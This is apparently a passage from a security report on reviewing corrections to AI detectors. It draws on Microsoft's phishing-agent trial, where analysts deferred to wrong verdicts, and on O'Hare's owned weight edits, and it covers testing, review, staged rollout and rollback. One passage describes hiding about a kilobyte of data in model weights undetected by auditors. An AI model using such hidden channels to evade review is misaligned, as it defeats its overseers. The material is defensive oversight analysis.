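The performance figures for the agent come from Microsoft, and independent tests are hard to find. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes the company's own trial, in which 167 outside security analysts each sorted 25 emails. These were drawn from 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which were malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so the researchers planted mistakes by attaching the wrong verdict, and a plausible justification for it, to some of the emails.

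One group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, while a control group sorted the emails without them:

| Analysts' own errors | With the agent's verdict | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a malicious email that the agent called harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Flagged a harmless email that the agent called malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Flagged a harmless email that the agent called harmless | 14% | 35% |

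Seeing the agent's verdict helped analysts when it correctly cleared an email, but when the verdict was wrong, they missed far more attacks. The difference in the middle row could be due to chance. The analysts had some reason to defer to the agent, because the researchers had told them that about 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were correct.

Bono concludes that analysts don't need to review emails the agent has judged harmless, and the product closes those alerts automatically. This saves a lot of time, but it means analysts never get the chance to correct a missed attack. The trial imitated an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails, which was close to Microsoft's internal measurements at the time. At that rate, the agent would close one in five real phishing reports without human review. A lesson that made the agent too lenient would cause it to close more of them, and analysts wouldn't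 see the errors.

Microsoft's headline figure of 6.5 times compares the number of malicious emails found per minute of analysts' time. Pinkston writes that the agent "identified 6.5X more malicious alerts", and Microsoft (2026) repeats the comparison with analysts working alone. The total could not have risen that much, because those analysts found 79% of the malicious emails in the trial. Most of the gain came from skipping emails that the agent had judged harmless, and it shrank to 3.1 times under more pessimistic assumptions about the agent's accuracy and the share of malicious emails. The other two figures that Pinkston quotes, a 77% improvement in accuracy and 53% more time spent on real threats, come from the same trial.

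Nobody in the trial taught the agent a lesson. It therefore can't show whether feedback improves the agent's later verdicts.

### Weights reserved for one party's corrections

Microsoft's design avoids weight edits. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) keeps them but tries to limit what each one can affect. O'Hare's design is for organisations that apply the same published rule and have private evidence that it is wrong for their own cases. The main example is a European standard for electronic parts in spacecraft. The standard allows a certain transistor to run at up to 72 volts, but radiation tests on one batch found failures a little above 65.

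The design starts by writing the published rule into a small neural network. In a simplified version, the network calculates:

output = 1 − (shortfall on the first requirement) − (shortfall on the second requirement)

Each shortfall is zero if the part meets the requirement and a whole number otherwise. The network accepts a part if the output is at least 0.5, so it makes exactly the same decisions as the rule. It also has one spare unit for each organisation, and these units have no effect at first.

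Suppose the rule requires a safety margin of 2, but company A's tests show that its own parts need 4. Its spare unit can subtract a further penalty:

penalty = 4 − margin − 100 (if the part isn't company A's), or zero if this is negative

A part from company A with a margin of 3 gets a penalty of 1, which lowers the network's output from 1 to 0, so the network rejects the part. For an identical part from company B, the calculation gives −99, so the penalty is zero and the decision doesn't change. The large number prevents company A's edit from affecting any other company's parts. To withdraw the edit, the software resets the unit's weights to their starting values, which restores the earlier network exactly.

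Company A picks a correction from a fixed menu, such as "for our parts of this class, raise the margin by 2". A neutral body then calculates these weights from the chosen option and ignores any weights the company submits. In O'Hare's main experiment, the menu had 127 options, including no change.

Before proposing a correction, the company's software has to pass an evidence test:

1. It tries every option on the company's records and picks the one that leaves the fewest errors.
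2. It counts how many records the option fixes, minus how many it breaks.
3. It makes 199 artificial sets of records in which the published rule is right and any disagreements are random mistakes.
4. It repeats the whole search on each set and counts how often luck alone produces an improvement at least as large.
5. It proposes the correction only if this happens rarely enough.

Step 4 repeats the search because at least one of 127 options will often look good by chance. The people who removed words from a film-review classifier had no such protection.

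O'Hare tested the design on synthetic data, with three organisations with 30 records each. The corrected network made the right decision in 96.6% of cases, compared with 91.7% for the unchanged rule and 92.5% to 94.1% for seven other ways of learning from the records. However, O'Hare had drawn the true exceptions from the menu, so the right answer was always one of the options. With only ten records, the software proposed a correction 22% of the time, and accuracy rose only to 93.0%.

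The evidence test also can't detect records that are about the wrong thing. When each organisation's software used another organisation's records by mistake, it still proposed a correction 78% of the time, and 83% of those proposals made the decisions worse. Only a separate set of trusted examples could catch this, and O'Hare acknowledges that no such set exists for any of the applications considered. No one tested whether an attacker could get a false correction accepted.

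O'Hare also concedes that if the shared model is just a fixed rule, a table of exceptions beside it would make the same decisions and be easier to read. A table beside a trained network could also give the same results as the reserved weights. The weights do put the model and its exceptions in one file that a single procedure can check, but this seems a small benefit. The more useful idea for security is to give every correction an owner, a limited scope and a way to withdraw it, which doesn't require editing weights.

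A malware detector would need two changes to the design. First, it would need options that make the rule more lenient, which is what the payroll analyst wants. Every option on O'Hare's menu makes the rule stricter, and in a test where the true exceptions were lenient, the software never proposed anything and accuracy stayed at 93.5%. Second, it would need a reliable way to identify whose item it is checking. A transistor's part number can serve that purpose, but a file name is unreliable because an attacker can copy it. A digital signature made with the firm's own key would be much better.

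### How much does a clean test prove?

Confinement protects other people's items, but an edit may still be wrong for the items it is meant to change. A reviewer will want to test it on those, and may find no new errors at all. If the edit's true error rate is p and the test uses n independent examples, then:

chance of seeing no errors = (1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 10%, the chance of seeing no errors in 28 examples is 0.9²⁸, or about 5%. A clean result on 28 examples is therefore good evidence that the rate is below roughly 10%, but it can't rule out 5% or even 9%. More generally, a clean result on n examples is good evidence that the rate is below roughly 3/n, because for a small error rate p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3.

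| Examples tested, with no errors | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 28 | about 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

O'Hare does a similar calculation for electronic parts. A tester would need to test 22 parts without a failure to claim, with 90% confidence, that at least 90% of a batch will survive. The largest batch in the compiled test reports had only 15 parts.

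The upper limit on the true error rate is higher if a test finds errors. In GAM Changer, the edit for the oldest pneumonia patients caused two errors among 28 people, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%.

The test examples have to include items that the edit could affect. Suppose an edit changes the verdict on one download in a thousand. A test on 3,000 random downloads would include only about three of those, so finding no errors would be very weak evidence that the changed verdicts are right. The reviewer should run both versions of the model, list the items whose verdicts differ and test a sample of those. The examples also have to be independent, because 300 slightly altered copies of one malicious program are closer to one example than to 300.

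In one case from O'Hare's early experiments, passing a test was weak evidence that an edit was correct. Two language models wrote weight edits directly, and both left out the same term of the published rule. Their edits fitted every record the organisation had, but gave wrong answers for 1,575 of the 124,416 possible parts, or about 1.3%. At that error rate, a random sample of thirty parts would contain no errors about two times in three.

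Someone who keeps adjusting an edit until it passes can't use the 3/n rule either. If 20 edits all have a true error rate of 3/n, each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes by luck is about 64%. O'Hare suggests limiting how many times each organisation may submit an edit, and not revealing which examples the edit failed. This also stops people from working out the trusted labels by trial and error.

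A small network may need a long time to collect enough examples. To show that an edit misses less than 0.1% of malware, the million-download network would need about 3,000 malicious files, which would take a month to collect at 100 a day. AMICO's university network, with 24 confirmed malicious downloads a day, would need about four months. Even then, the result covers only malware like that in the test. Attackers also don't choose files at random, so one who discovers what falls in the missed 0.1% can use it every time.

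### A second reviewer

A second person can catch corrections that are too broad, rest on a wrong fact or come from a stolen account. Nobody could review all 1,100 alerts twice, but corrections that change the model itself are much rarer. SigmaHQ's maintainers added about one exclusion every two days over nine years, few enough for someone to read each one properly.

The second reviewer should judge the file before seeing the first analyst's verdict. If a colleague's verdict influences reviewers as much as the AI agent's did in Bono's trial, a reviewer who sees it would catch about half of the wrongly cleared attacks instead of five-sixths. A person's verdict may well have a weaker or stronger influence, since the trial tested only the agent's. Two analysts with the same training may also have the same blind spot, which judging separately doesn't fix.

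Adding more voters isn't a reliable alternative. O'Hare tried letting three organisations vote on changes to a shared model. Under majority rule, an edit that harmed one organisation passed with the votes of the two it didn't affect. When the vote had to be unanimous and some records contained errors, a mistaken organisation blocked the correct change in 32 of 200 trials. One organisation could also estimate another's private limit by proposing changes and watching how it voted. After nine proposals, it estimated the limit at 37, and the true value was 38.

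Reading the edited weights is a poor way to review a correction. In O'Hare's experiments, a single free-form edit could hide 7,989 bits, or about a kilobyte, without changing any decision. When the hidden data looked like plausible engineering choices, an auditor caught three of the four edits that contained it, but also flagged two of four clean ones. If the reviewer's software instead calculates the weights from a plain description of the correction, the submitter can't hide data in them, and the reviewer only has to judge the description.

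Review takes longest when the reviewer has to reconstruct what the first analyst already knows. For the payroll program, a reviewer with a link to the firm's own source code could check the correction in a minute. If the only evidence is "I recognise this program", the reviewer has to either repeat the investigation or take the analyst's word for it.

### Running the old and new models together

In a trial run, the old model keeps making the decisions while the edited one scores the same items in the background. This can reveal side effects that neither reviewer thought of, before they do harm.

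It works particularly well for edits that make a detector more lenient. Suppose the payroll analyst's cut to the weight for "unsigned" would remove 300 false alarms a day but also let through three malicious files. During the trial, the old model still raises all 303 alerts and analysts deal with them as usual. Their verdicts show what the edit would have released, and no extra investigations are needed. If they recognise 85% of real attacks and make their mistakes independently, the chance that they miss all three is about 0.3%. They shouldn't see the new model's verdicts, for the reason Bono's results suggest.

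This depends on someone reading the alerts. If analysts have time to read only 100 of the 1,100 alerts each day, chosen at random, they would need about 11 days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the malicious files that the edit would release.

Edits that make a detector stricter are harder to try out, because the new model flags files that the old one lets through, and those alerts create extra work. Comparing the models also won't reveal an attack that both miss. The trial delays the benefit of a good correction, so the analysts keep getting the 300 false alarms until it ends.

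### Releasing a change in stages

The next step could be to let the edited model make real decisions on a small share of computers. This limits the damage from a bad edit, but some kinds of damage show up much sooner than others. One per cent of the million-download network would handle about 10,000 downloads a day, one of them malicious. If an edit raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, it would cause about ten extra false alarms on the first day. If it let through another 5% of the malware, it would miss about one extra malicious file every 20 days, without raising an alert.

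A lack of reported problems in the first few weeks is therefore weak evidence that a more lenient edit is safe. It would help to keep the old model running in the background on the computers that use the new one, because it would still flag files that only the new model misses.

Graewer recommends introducing Microsoft's agent itself in stages. Under this plan, an organisation starts the agent on a controlled subset of alerts, allows 30 days to establish a baseline before adding another agent, and reviews its decisions every month. The review covers the false-positive rate, but Graewer doesn't mention the rate of missed attacks, which is harder to measure. Analysts could estimate that rate by checking a random sample of the alerts that the agent closed as harmless.

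It also matters which computers receive the correction first. IT staff know how to deal with a false alarm, but a first group made up of their computers may leave out the finance staff whom phishing campaigns target.

### Taking a correction back

Rollback limits how long a mistake lasts, including mistakes that got past every earlier check. It is easiest when each correction is a separate item, like one of Microsoft's lessons or O'Hare's reserved units. If analysts have reshaped the same curve five times, removing only the second change is much harder because the later changes built on it. Restoring the version from before the second change would also discard the three good corrections that followed.

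A wrong label is hard to undo because its effect stays in the model's weights until the next retraining. Designers should keep the earlier model, the training data and the list of corrections together so that they can rebuild the detector without the wrong label.

Microsoft's agent lets administrators reject feedback only one entry at a time. If an intruder used a stolen account to add 50 lessons, an administrator would have to find and reject each one. Removing the agent deletes all its feedback, including the good lessons.

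Rolling back a correction can't undo what the model has already let through. Similarly, O'Hare notes that withdrawing an edit doesn't erase the information it revealed to other organisations. After removing a bad exception, a security team has to find the files that the exception let through and check them again, which is possible only if the software recorded which correction affected which verdict. Microsoft's documentation doesn't describe any automatic recheck of alerts that the agent closed while a rejected lesson was in use.

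Somebody also has to notice that a correction has gone wrong. If nobody does, an expiry date helps by removing the exception automatically. The false alarm may come back, but its return prompts an analyst to decide whether the exception is still right. The documentation mentions no expiry date for lessons.

### When an attack takes 85 minutes

All these safeguards take time. According to Microsoft, a phishing campaign a year earlier lasted about 14 days, while comparable recent activity lasted 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. The figures come from an announcement for a product that promises faster defence, so they may be extreme cases. But if the growth was steady, it doubled the number of targets about every ten minutes. A half-hour wait for a second reviewer would have let the number of targets grow seven- or eightfold, and a trial run would have started after the attack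 was over.

The delay matters mainly for corrections that make a detector stricter. An analyst who has just recognised a new phishing campaign should be able to block its sender or link without waiting for approval. If she is wrong, some genuine emails arrive late. Someone can review the block afterwards, and a short expiry date limits the harm if nobody does.

Microsoft uses much the same approach for software flaws. Attackers can exploit these within hours, but organisations often take days or weeks to patch them. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) describes vulnerability shielding, a feature that chooses the narrowest protection expected to work and applies it until the organisation installs the patch. During an active attack, it does this without waiting for a person. The feature is still in preview, and the announcement gives no figures for how often it blocks something legitimate.

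Corrections that make a detector more lenient are usually less urgent than those that make it stricter. If a detector blocks an accounting department's payroll program, an exception for that one file solves the problem within minutes. Lowering the weight for every unsigned file can wait for a second reviewer and a month-long trial. Attackers may try to set off so many false alarms that analysts rush to loosen the detector, so a sudden flood of false alarms is a reason to change the weights more slowly.
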